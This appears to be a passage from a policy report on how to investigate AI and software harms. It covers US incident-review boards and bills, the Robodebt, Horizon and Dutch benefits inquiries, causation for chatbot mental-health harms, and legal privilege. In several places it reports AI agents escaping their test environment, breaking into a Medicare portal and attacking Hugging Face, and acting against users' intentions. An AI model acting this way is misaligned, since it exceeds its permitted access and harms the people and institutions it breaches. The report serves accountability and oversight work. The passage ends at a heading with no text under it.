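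The US Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews. The first examined a flaw in Log4j, a piece of software that a huge number of programs use. The second examined Lapsus$, a group of young hackers. The third, published in April 2024, examined how a Chinese group broke into Microsoft's email service and read senior American officials' messages. The board found that the break-in was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

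The Microsoft review also shows that an outsider can push a company to correct its own postmortem. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it believed was the likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. It told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board could do its work without subpoenas because Microsoft cooperated. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, since the federal government was both a victim of the attack and a very large customer.

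Voluntary cooperation generally worked less well, because the board had little leverage over a company that preferred not to answer. The board also never published a review of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies entered government networks through a software update, although Biden had ordered it to review that attack first.

In January 2025, within about a day of the Trump administration taking office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and never finished. DHS could end the board's work easily because it existed only under an executive order. DHS had sought a firmer legal basis for it by drafting *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress did not pass the bill.

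### Two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in 2026 would establish a new board by law. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act. The table draws on press coverage of the bills by ExecutiveGov, SC Media (*New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*) and Infosecurity Magazine.

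| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Major cyber incidents affecting federal civilian systems or other systems, particularly critical infrastructure | Major cyber incidents affecting US organisations, including attacks linked to AI, after a majority vote of the board |
| Members | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Number not reported, with rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
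| Home | An independent federal body | Part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Subpoena power | Yes | None reported, though the bill has rules on access to information |
| Publication | Public findings and recommendations | Public criteria for choosing incidents, but no reported duty to publish findings |
| Liability | No rule reported | The board assigns no civil or criminal liability |
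| Status | Introduced in the Senate | Introduced in the House on 18 November 2026 |

On paper, Markey's board looks much stronger than the ROOT CAUSE Act's, because it could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings. The ROOT CAUSE Act has support from both parties, but its board might have to rely on voluntary cooperation, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did, and would depend on CISA for support. Lawmakers say nearly 1,000 people, about a third of CISA's workforce, have left or lost their roles since January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*.

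Accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act also differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign liability, which would leave courts free to do so. ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings, which suggests much broader protection for companies. The final wording would have to make clear which one Congress intends.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how easily a law's trigger can exclude the event that inspired it. Two representatives introduced the bill, which would let DHS order a dangerous AI system to shut down, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test, and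 most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. An investigation board with the same trigger might have been unable to open a case.

Both board bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Those majorities should help Markey if he has to reintroduce his bill, though the president could still veto it.

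Passing a law would not guarantee a working board either. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, was set up by law to have five members, but it had only one from 2020 until early 2022.

### Models outside the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to reduce risk, not to establish blame, and they can demand information and enter premises. This follows the aviation model closely, but it covers only self-driving vehicles, so it would not help with an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

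Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This gives it some of the access that METR lacked. But the Commission also enforces the Act and can impose fines, so employees who speak openly to its experts may be helping to build a case against their company.

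The Dutch Safety Board could also investigate an AI company, because it can investigate accidents in almost any field. In 2021 it published a report on security breaches involving Citrix software. That investigation required specialists who understood the subject, but not a new agency.

### Does the aviation analogy hold?

An AI board could get much of the expertise it needs from other organizations. It could have a developer's engineers help gather facts but not write the analysis, as the NTSB does with a manufacturer's engineers. It could also hire METR, which would then get access through the board's legal powers and depend less on a company's goodwill. The board would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a company's explanation was incomplete.

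Secrecy is a harder problem. Khlaaf is right that other industries let investigators see valuable designs, but the secrets in an AI case may be the facts that explain it. A crash report can often leave out how a manufacturer makes a part, but if a model learned its behaviour from a particular mix of rewards, a report has to describe those rewards to explain the cause. The board could see the details in confidence and publish a more general finding, which people would have more reason to trust if the company had no say in the redactions.

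AI also changes too fast for the NTSB's usual timetable, since a leading model may have several successors by the time a report is finished. OpenAI had withdrawn its research model within weeks of the attack. A board would therefore need the power to order a company to preserve a model and its training records immediately. It should also publish urgent recommendations before it has determined the causes, as the NTSB sometimes does.

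A board would have to choose which incidents to investigate, because there would be too many to investigate them all. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 report by METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions. The NTSB has the same problem with road crashes and investigates only a tiny share of them. A board could leave most cases to the companies, require a short report on each, and investigate the few that were serious or seemed to reveal something new. Markey's bill adds a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. American aviation has had such a system since 1976, and NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator.

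It is less clear that one board should cover both agents and everyday algorithms. Someone investigating an escaped agent needs transcripts, network logs and a copy of the model. If a city's software wrongly refuses housing benefit to thousands of people, there may be no single moment of failure, and the investigator needs case files, statistics and knowledge of benefits law. Neither board bill would cover such software unless a cyber incident was involved, so both bills are far narrower in this respect than Shneiderman's proposal.

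One board could do both kinds of work if it had separate teams, as the NTSB has different specialists for ships and aircraft. But a new board with a small budget would probably do better to start with agents, because regulators already know the rules for benefits, lending and medicine, while outside investigators can't examine agents until the developer invites them.

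## How is causation established when the harm is spread over many people?

Software can harm many people without any single event for an investigator to reconstruct. For example, a government program can send wrong bills to thousands of people, and a chatbot may leave some of its users lonelier. Someone can usually prove that a bill was wrong by recalculating it, but explaining why nobody stopped the program is harder. If the harm is loneliness or despair, investigators may struggle even to establish whom the software affected.

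### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software compared the income people declared with what their employers told the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer gave. Suppose a woman correctly claims benefits during 13 fortnights without work, then earns $26,000 in the next 13. The software assigns her $1,000 of income in each of the 26 fortnights, and so calculates that the government overpaid her while she was earning nothing. Her payslips would be enough to show that she owed nothing.

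The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had to explain how such an obvious error lasted for four years. It could compel testimony and documents, and it reported hearing 115 witnesses and receiving more than 958,000 documents. Direct evidence of what had happened was still scarce, so the commission reconstructed many decisions from emails and briefing papers.

In its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission compares Robodebt with earlier practice. Officials had matched tax and welfare records for years and had sometimes used averaging, often with the recipient's agreement, but they treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay records. Under Robodebt, the averaged figure counted as proof unless the recipient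 could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The comparison is much like a counterfactual test, because the same data had led to far less harm when officials checked it.

The commission attributed the scheme's survival to people's decisions. In 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and claimed that no new legislation was necessary. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, officials defended it with weak legal advice, disregarded tribunal decisions against it, and never acted on a law firm's draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The government also hired the consultancy PwC to help with some of the scheme's clumsier parts,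 but never took delivery of its critical report.

Robodebt contained no learned component. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission calling it "a system of business rules". The software also had bugs, such as deleting income that people had declared, but fixing them all would have left the averaging in place. The commission recommended that governments open such rules to independent experts, who could have spotted the averaging quickly, though publishing the code of a learned model would help much less.

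The government eventually refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people. It cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, so it did not have to work out what each person really owed. Some recipients probably had been overpaid, which means the refunds do not measure how many debts were false.

Individual responsibility needed a separate investigation. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which had to decide whether their conduct was corrupt as the law defines it (NACC, 2026). NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. One of the two was a senior manager who intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison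 but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC cleared Morrison, the minister at the time, and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to the departments. These findings are compatible with the royal commission's, because officials can do enormous damage without acting corruptly.

### Horizon and the Dutch childcare benefits

The British Post Office used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system with no learned component, to track money in its branches. Bugs sometimes made Horizon report losses that had never happened, and the Post Office then demanded the money from branch operators or prosecuted them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

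Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false figures. The inquiry concludes that a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known this, while the Post Office maintained that the data was always accurate. The convictions required both a bug and an organisation that treated a computer's figures as proof of theft, as Robodebt's officials later treated an average as proof of debt. But unlike Robodebt's averages, some Horizon shortfalls were real, because staff do make mistakes. Proof that Horizon could produce false shortfalls therefore did not establish which shortfalls were false.

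The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began in September 2020 and gained legal powers to compel evidence in June 2021. Its *Information sheet for media* (2025) lists 226 days of hearings and 298 witnesses. The first volume of its report covers the human impact and compensation. The detailed account of who knew what is still to come, and the other five volumes were unpublished in late November 2026. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), the inquiry's chair attributes part of the delay to the volume of evidence. He must also write to everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies, which makes the findings fairer but takes time. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that police were focusing on 15 suspects.

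The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is the only one of the three that involved a learned model. During the 2010s the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents to repay benefits. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier applications to give each new application a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that the officials received no explanation of the scores.

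The model helped choose whom to check, but officials decided what happened next. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back because a parent had failed to document a small payment, and the highest administrative court accepted this practice until October 2019. If officials had reclaimed only the amount in question, most families with high scores would have lost far less money. If they had removed the model but kept full repayment, they would probably still have ruined families, but different ones, including some selected by other methods. Both the model and the repayment rule contributed to the harm, but the rule explains more of it.

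Parliament held two inquiries and questioned witnesses under oath in both. The first, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), focused on the harsh recovery of benefits, and the government resigned a month later. The second, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), found failures by the government, parliament and the courts.

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixed rules | Faulty accounting software | A learned model for selecting cases, alongside fixed rules |
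| Length of inquiry | Under 11 months | More than six years, unfinished | About half a year, then two years |
| Main failure | Officials treated averages as proof and hid legal doubts | The Post Office treated false data as reliable | Officials reclaimed whole benefits for small errors |

None of these inquiries depended on explaining a neural network, which was reasonable because people's decisions account for most of the harm. The inquiries therefore offer little guidance for a case in which a learned model makes the final decision and nobody can state the rule it applied.

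### The Australian hearings on OpenAI

A parliamentary committee can question a company much sooner than a royal commission can report. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 6 October a committee of 12 MPs and senators questioned OpenAI about it (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

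Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses and demand documents, and parliament can punish people who refuse. But a summons has little force against someone who stays in California, so the committee had to question the person OpenAI chose to send. Committee members also have no direct way to check technical answers given at a hearing, such as Anthropic's statement that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

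More precise evidence came from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released in November at a senator's request. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. These records show how both OpenAI and the government lost time, but not why the agent broke in.

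### General and specific causation

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also faced a much harder causal question. Families claimed that 13 people had taken their own lives because Horizon reported false shortfalls. The inquiry considers a causal connection a real possibility but makes no definitive finding. The chair lacked the medical evidence to reach one, and the law does not allow him to determine civil liability.

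Scientists and courts separate two questions in such cases. General causation is whether an exposure can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it did so in a particular person. For example, smoking can cause lung cancer, but a particular smoker's case may have another cause.

Statistics about a group can give a starting estimate for one person. If R is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred otherwise is

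(R − 1) / R.

If 3 in 1,000 people would become depressed in a year without using a product, and 4 in 1,000 would if they used it, R is 4/3 and the share of users' cases attributed to the product is one quarter. A depressed user with no other evidence could show only a 25 per cent chance that the product was responsible, which would not win a civil case that requires more than 50 per cent. Yet among a million users, the product would have caused 1,000 cases that year. The formula also leaves out people who would have become depressed anyway but did so sooner because of the product.

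R is itself hard to estimate. One reason is confounding, in which something else affects both the exposure and the outcome. For example, the end of a marriage may lead someone to talk to a chatbot at night and also to become depressed. Another is reverse causation, since people who are already lonely may turn to chatbots for company.

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the order of events, whether more exposure brings more harm, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence and analogy with known causes. He did not intend them as a checklist for proving causation. Only the order of events is necessary, because a cause has to come before its effect. For chatbots, experiments and the order of events are the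 most useful, because a lonely person may use a chatbot more as the loneliness gets worse, which produces the same pattern as a chatbot that makes people lonelier the more they use it.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap. With about 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

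These numbers are alarming, but they do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or roughly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have talked to it shortly before their deaths, and their relatives might find disturbing conversations.

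If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 5 per cent, there would be about 70 more or 70 fewer deaths a week, but neither effect would be visible in OpenAI's percentages. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT, or compare users who were randomly assigned different versions.

The estimates also depend on software that classifies conversations. If it wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 users who showed no sign of suicidal intent, it would add about 800,000 people to the count, equal to two thirds of OpenAI's whole estimate. OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot.

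### Trials and long-term studies

The best-known trial of ordinary chatbot use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with it were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so the causation could run the other way. The randomly assigned conditions had smaller and more mixed effects. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

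A smaller trial, reported in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* (Li and colleagues, 2026), did include such a comparison. For two weeks, about 300 new university students exchanged daily messages with a chatbot or another student, or wrote short journal entries. Messaging another student reduced loneliness, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. This is evidence against large benefits for lonely students, but not evidence of harm.

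Therapy chatbots can do better. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or wait. Among those with depression, symptom scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. Staff monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about unsupervised general chatbots. The trial also compared Therabot only with waiting, which is easier to outperform than another treatment.

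In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year to study the direction of cause. People who used chatbots for company tended to feel more isolated later, and people who felt isolated tended to use chatbots more later. Chatbot use and isolation may therefore each increase the other, although a change during the year, such as losing a job, could have contributed to both.

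Social-media feeds have been around longer, and researchers have tested them on more people. Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied more than 35,000 American adults and paid some of them to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. On a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, leaving Facebook improved people's scores by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.04. The larger effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This is good evidence of a small average harm to adults in those weeks, but it can't show what would happen to teenagers, or what would happen if everyone's friends left too.

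Average effects can also hide severe harm to a few people, and trials are far too small to detect it. In a four-week trial of 1,000 people, researchers would expect about 0.007 suicides at the worldwide rate. They also have an ethical duty to exclude people in crisis from most trials, so the people at greatest risk are often missing from the results.

### How coroners and courts decide about one person

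Coroners and juries have to decide cases without waiting for a larger trial. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At her inquest in 2022, the coroner heard that in her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. He also heard from a child psychiatrist and from executives of Meta and Pinterest. He concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content".

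An English coroner decides such questions on the balance of probabilities, meaning what is more likely than not. The content only had to have contributed more than minimally, so Russell's depression could still have been a far more important cause. The coroner could reach this finding because he had evidence of what Russell herself saw, when she saw it and how it might have affected her. He did not have to estimate how many teenagers react the same way, and he had no power to hold Meta or Pinterest liable.

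In March 2026, a US jury decided a leading social-media case in which a young woman in Los Angeles argued that the design of Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health as a child. Under California law, the companies' negligence had to be a substantial factor in her harm but did not have to be its only cause. The jury found both companies negligent and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. These percentages are a division of legal responsibility that no experiment could have measured. Both companies said they would appeal.

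In the first prominent chatbot case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in 2024. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence about causation. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, arguing that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that he had shown signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT and that it had directed him to help more than 100 times.

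These standards do not fit on one scale, with 50 per cent certainty for a civil court and 95 per cent for science. The usual 5 per cent significance level limits how often researchers would announce an effect if there were none, but it does not make each announced effect 95 per cent certain. Researchers also usually estimate average effects, while a court decides whether one person was harmed. A jury could therefore be right that Instagram harmed one woman even if its average effect is close to zero, and a large average effect would not prove that it harmed her.

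Unlike population studies, Raine's case has a record of what he and ChatGPT wrote to each other. If OpenAI has kept the model, investigators could also restart the conversation at different points and count how often the model gives a dangerous reply. This could show whether the replies were predictable or a fluke, but not what Raine would have done if he had received different ones.

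## Can an investigation serve learning while courts decide liability?

A court deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a death like Raine's needs the company's records and its employees' testimony, and so does an investigator trying to prevent similar deaths. But an engineer will probably tell an investigator less if she expects a lawyer to read her words out in court. If the law keeps her words out of court, the people harmed may lose evidence they need to get compensation, or even to learn what happened.

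### Aviation's compromise

Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from court cases about liability. ICAO's Annex 13, as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and excludes blame and liability. Courts may still decide who was at fault, but under ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) they must do so in separate proceedings.

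In the United States, the separation depends on a rule of evidence. The statute, published on govinfo, bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a "civil action for damages" over matters in the report. The board's regulation, *§ 835.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, applies this ban only to reports that contain the board's determinations, such as the probable cause. Lawyers may still use the factual reports, including those from the specialist groups. For example, a lawyer suing Uber over the Tempe crash could have shown a jury how the software classified Herzberg at each moment, but not the board's finding that Uber's safety culture was inadequate, which the lawyer would have had to prove with other witnesses.

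Courts also apply the rule to experts who rely on a report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge excluded the report and the parts of an expert's statement based on it. The rules for cockpit recordings are more flexible. According to the law firm Alan Armstrong Law, a judge can read the unpublished part of a transcript in private and release more of it to the parties if they need it for a fair trial.

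The American rule covers only civil suits, so it doesn't stop a prosecutor. The FBI takes priority over the NTSB if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that an intentional crime may have caused an accident. The FBI led the investigation of the 11 September 2001 hijackings, and the NTSB assisted. Carelessness doesn't trigger this handover, but prosecutors who suspect it can run their own inquiry, as they did with Vasquez.

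A court can release some of a safety investigation's records and withhold others. In 2015 a display aircraft crashed onto a road at Shoreham, in England, and killed 11 people, and the police asked the High Court for the safety investigators' records. The court released film from cameras in the cockpit but withheld what the pilot had told the investigators, partly because people might refuse to talk to them in later cases. The film would have existed whether or not the pilot cooperated, so releasing it did little to discourage future witnesses. Annex 13 calls for weighing the benefits of disclosure against its effect on future investigations.

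### Just culture

Protection from courts does little for a pilot whose airline will dismiss him for what he admits. Airlines and hospitals therefore try to maintain a "just culture", an idea that James Reason popularised in 1997. Managers punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, but not honest mistakes. David Marx, who helped bring the idea into American hospitals, later added a middle category for risky habits whose danger people have stopped noticing, and recommended coaching for those.

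At an AI company, a responder who misreads an alert has made an honest mistake. A responder who dismisses alerts unread, because everyone on the team does, has a risky habit, and the company should fix the alerts as well as coach the person. Someone who knows that agents have just escaped and still disables a monitor to finish an experiment on time is reckless.

James Reason suggested asking whether a similarly qualified person might have done the same in the same circumstances. OpenAI's on-call staff, who let a hacking test continue on 27 June 2026, would probably pass this check because they had no agreed list of behaviours to escalate. The question is less helpful when bad practice is common. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, which suggests a problem with its supervision but doesn't make watching a programme at the wheel an honest mistake.

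Dekker argues that who decides whether a mistake deserves blame matters more than where they draw the line. A manager who judges an engineer's mistake may have set the deadline that led to it. Just culture protects individual employees, but it doesn't require anyone to forgive the company they work for.

### How privilege changed breach investigations

After a computer break-in, American companies often put a lawyer in charge of the investigation to try to keep it confidential. Attorney-client privilege can cover what a technical consultant tells a lawyer who needs the information to give legal advice. A related rule protects documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

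*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5 per cent of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups". Another recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they did not want him to write that a server was vulnerable.

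Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the company makes three, one of the other six might have prevented the next break-in, and a plaintiff could use the list as evidence of negligence. Many clients therefore received the advice only orally or through a lawyer's summary. Investigators complained that lawyers made errors when passing it on, and that IT departments had no document to show managers when asking for money. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company had done well, so the worst failures were the least likely to get one.

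A federal court reinforced these habits in 2020 when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. One lawyer estimated that 75 per cent of cases had a written report before the ruling and at most 25 per cent did afterwards.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common each practice is. The forensic investigators might have exaggerated, since lawyers had taken control of their work. But the lawyers described the same practices, which makes the account more credible. The secrecy may not benefit clients much, because most break-ins never lead to a lawsuit and judges often order disclosure when one does. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that some law firms emphasise the risk of lawsuits partly to keep the business.

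### What AI companies face

AI companies have another reason to be cautious, because investigating a learned component creates new evidence. Suppose a company reruns a conversation that ended in a death and finds that its chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 12 per cent of runs. Its engineers need that figure to tell whether a fix works, but a plaintiff could use it to argue that the model was defective. A cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

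The lawsuits over a shooting in Canada show how hard it can be to get evidence that already exists. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police. In September 2026 the province's attorney general said OpenAI would not give the government her conversations, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company also went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents.

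By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them and to keep the chat records sealed, as McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees had considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI responds that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. It also used the records in its defence, stating that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, but the public could not check that statement while the records were sealed.

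On 3 December the judge refused most of the request, letting OpenAI hide only weapons instructions and one name in the complaints. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued that publicity might harm the Canadian police investigation, but that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy.

Like the cockpit film at Shoreham, the chat history existed before anyone began to investigate. Disclosing it may invade people's privacy, but it does not discourage employees from talking to investigators. The same is true of any internal messages in which staff discussed calling the police.

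Regulators create a different problem when the same agency investigates both to learn and to punish. The Decoder's *FTC looks at company practices around AI risks to minors* describes a 2025 inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, as focused on research, though it could lead to enforcement. In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a source who said the agency also planned to make executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

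Many of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought cooperating with the FTC was not worthwhile, because they expected it either to lack the staff for a case or to punish the company regardless. The FTC's investigation also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). If the agency demanded METR's interview notes, employees might be more guarded with the next outside investigator. There is no public evidence yet that the inquiry has made AI companies investigate less or write less down.

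Shareholders can sue too, and a lack of records may help them. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, shareholders accused the company's directors of neglecting safety. A Delaware court let the case proceed in 2021, partly because the board's minutes contained little discussion of safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, so their directors can't assume that avoiding written reports will protect them.

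### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | What it protects | What injured people can still use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege for safety statements | What people tell investigators, and the investigators' analysis | Logs, emails and sworn testimony | Companies may label ordinary records as safety statements |
| Safe harbour | People or companies that meet set conditions, from a particular penalty | All the evidence, unless the penalty is damages | Companies may do only enough to qualify |
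| Separate investigations | The legal team's work | The safety team's work | Witnesses may be guarded with both teams |
| Compulsory disclosure | Nothing, unless the law adds a protection | The facts the company has to disclose | Companies may avoid discovering more than they must |

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that would begin with the break-in and not depend on hiring a lawyer. It would cover technical staff's internal discussions, and a company could share protected material with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. In return, the company would have to publish standardised facts that plaintiffs could use. An AI version would need a clear starting point, because lawyers could otherwise dispute which messages it covered. For example, OpenAI's agents were misusing its software server by May 2026, but the company did not connect them with Hugging Face until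 July.

American aviation has a well-designed safe harbour. The regulator normally waives the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's system within ten days, unless the violation was criminal or caused an accident. AI regulators could similarly waive a fine for a company that promptly reports a near miss. Protecting a company from claims by people its model injured is harder to justify. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would protect developers from some claims involving professionals' use of AI if they published certain technical documents.

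The retailer Target ran two investigations after hackers stole its customers' card data in 2013. It accepted that plaintiffs could obtain material from the investigation required by the payment card industry, but successfully argued that the one directed by its lawyers was privileged. None of the lawyers in Schwarcz and colleagues' study used this approach, mainly because they thought it expensive and unnecessary. A large AI developer could afford two investigations, but an engineer who made a mistake would still have to describe it to both teams.

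Governments can also require companies to disclose information while limiting its use in court. American railways must report accidents, but the law reproduced in *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* bars anyone from using those reports in a damages suit. Curi reports that the Trump administration announced an industry-wide duty to report AI incidents in October 2026. A good law would require companies to disclose logs, test results and a timeline, and would protect only what employees tell safety investigators.

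### Do injured people pay for the protection?

Opponents object that protection can shield a company from the people it has injured. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, injured passengers and bereaved families wanted to use the NTSB's report at trial. United and General Electric, which had made the engine, asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to exclude all of it (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, 1991). Unlike large companies, many families can't afford to have experts repeat an investigation. In an AI case, the company may also hold nearly all the evidence, as Tesla did in the Benavides case.

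Defenders of protection reply that plaintiffs lose only the investigators' conclusions. Plaintiffs can still use the facts, question the same witnesses under oath, and read the report to learn which documents to request. Without protection, the company might never have allowed anyone to write a report. This reply is convincing in aviation because the NTSB publishes its factual reports. It would fail if an AI company investigated itself under privilege and published nothing, so lawmakers should require disclosure of the facts before they protect the rest of an investigation.

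### Does protection make people more candid?

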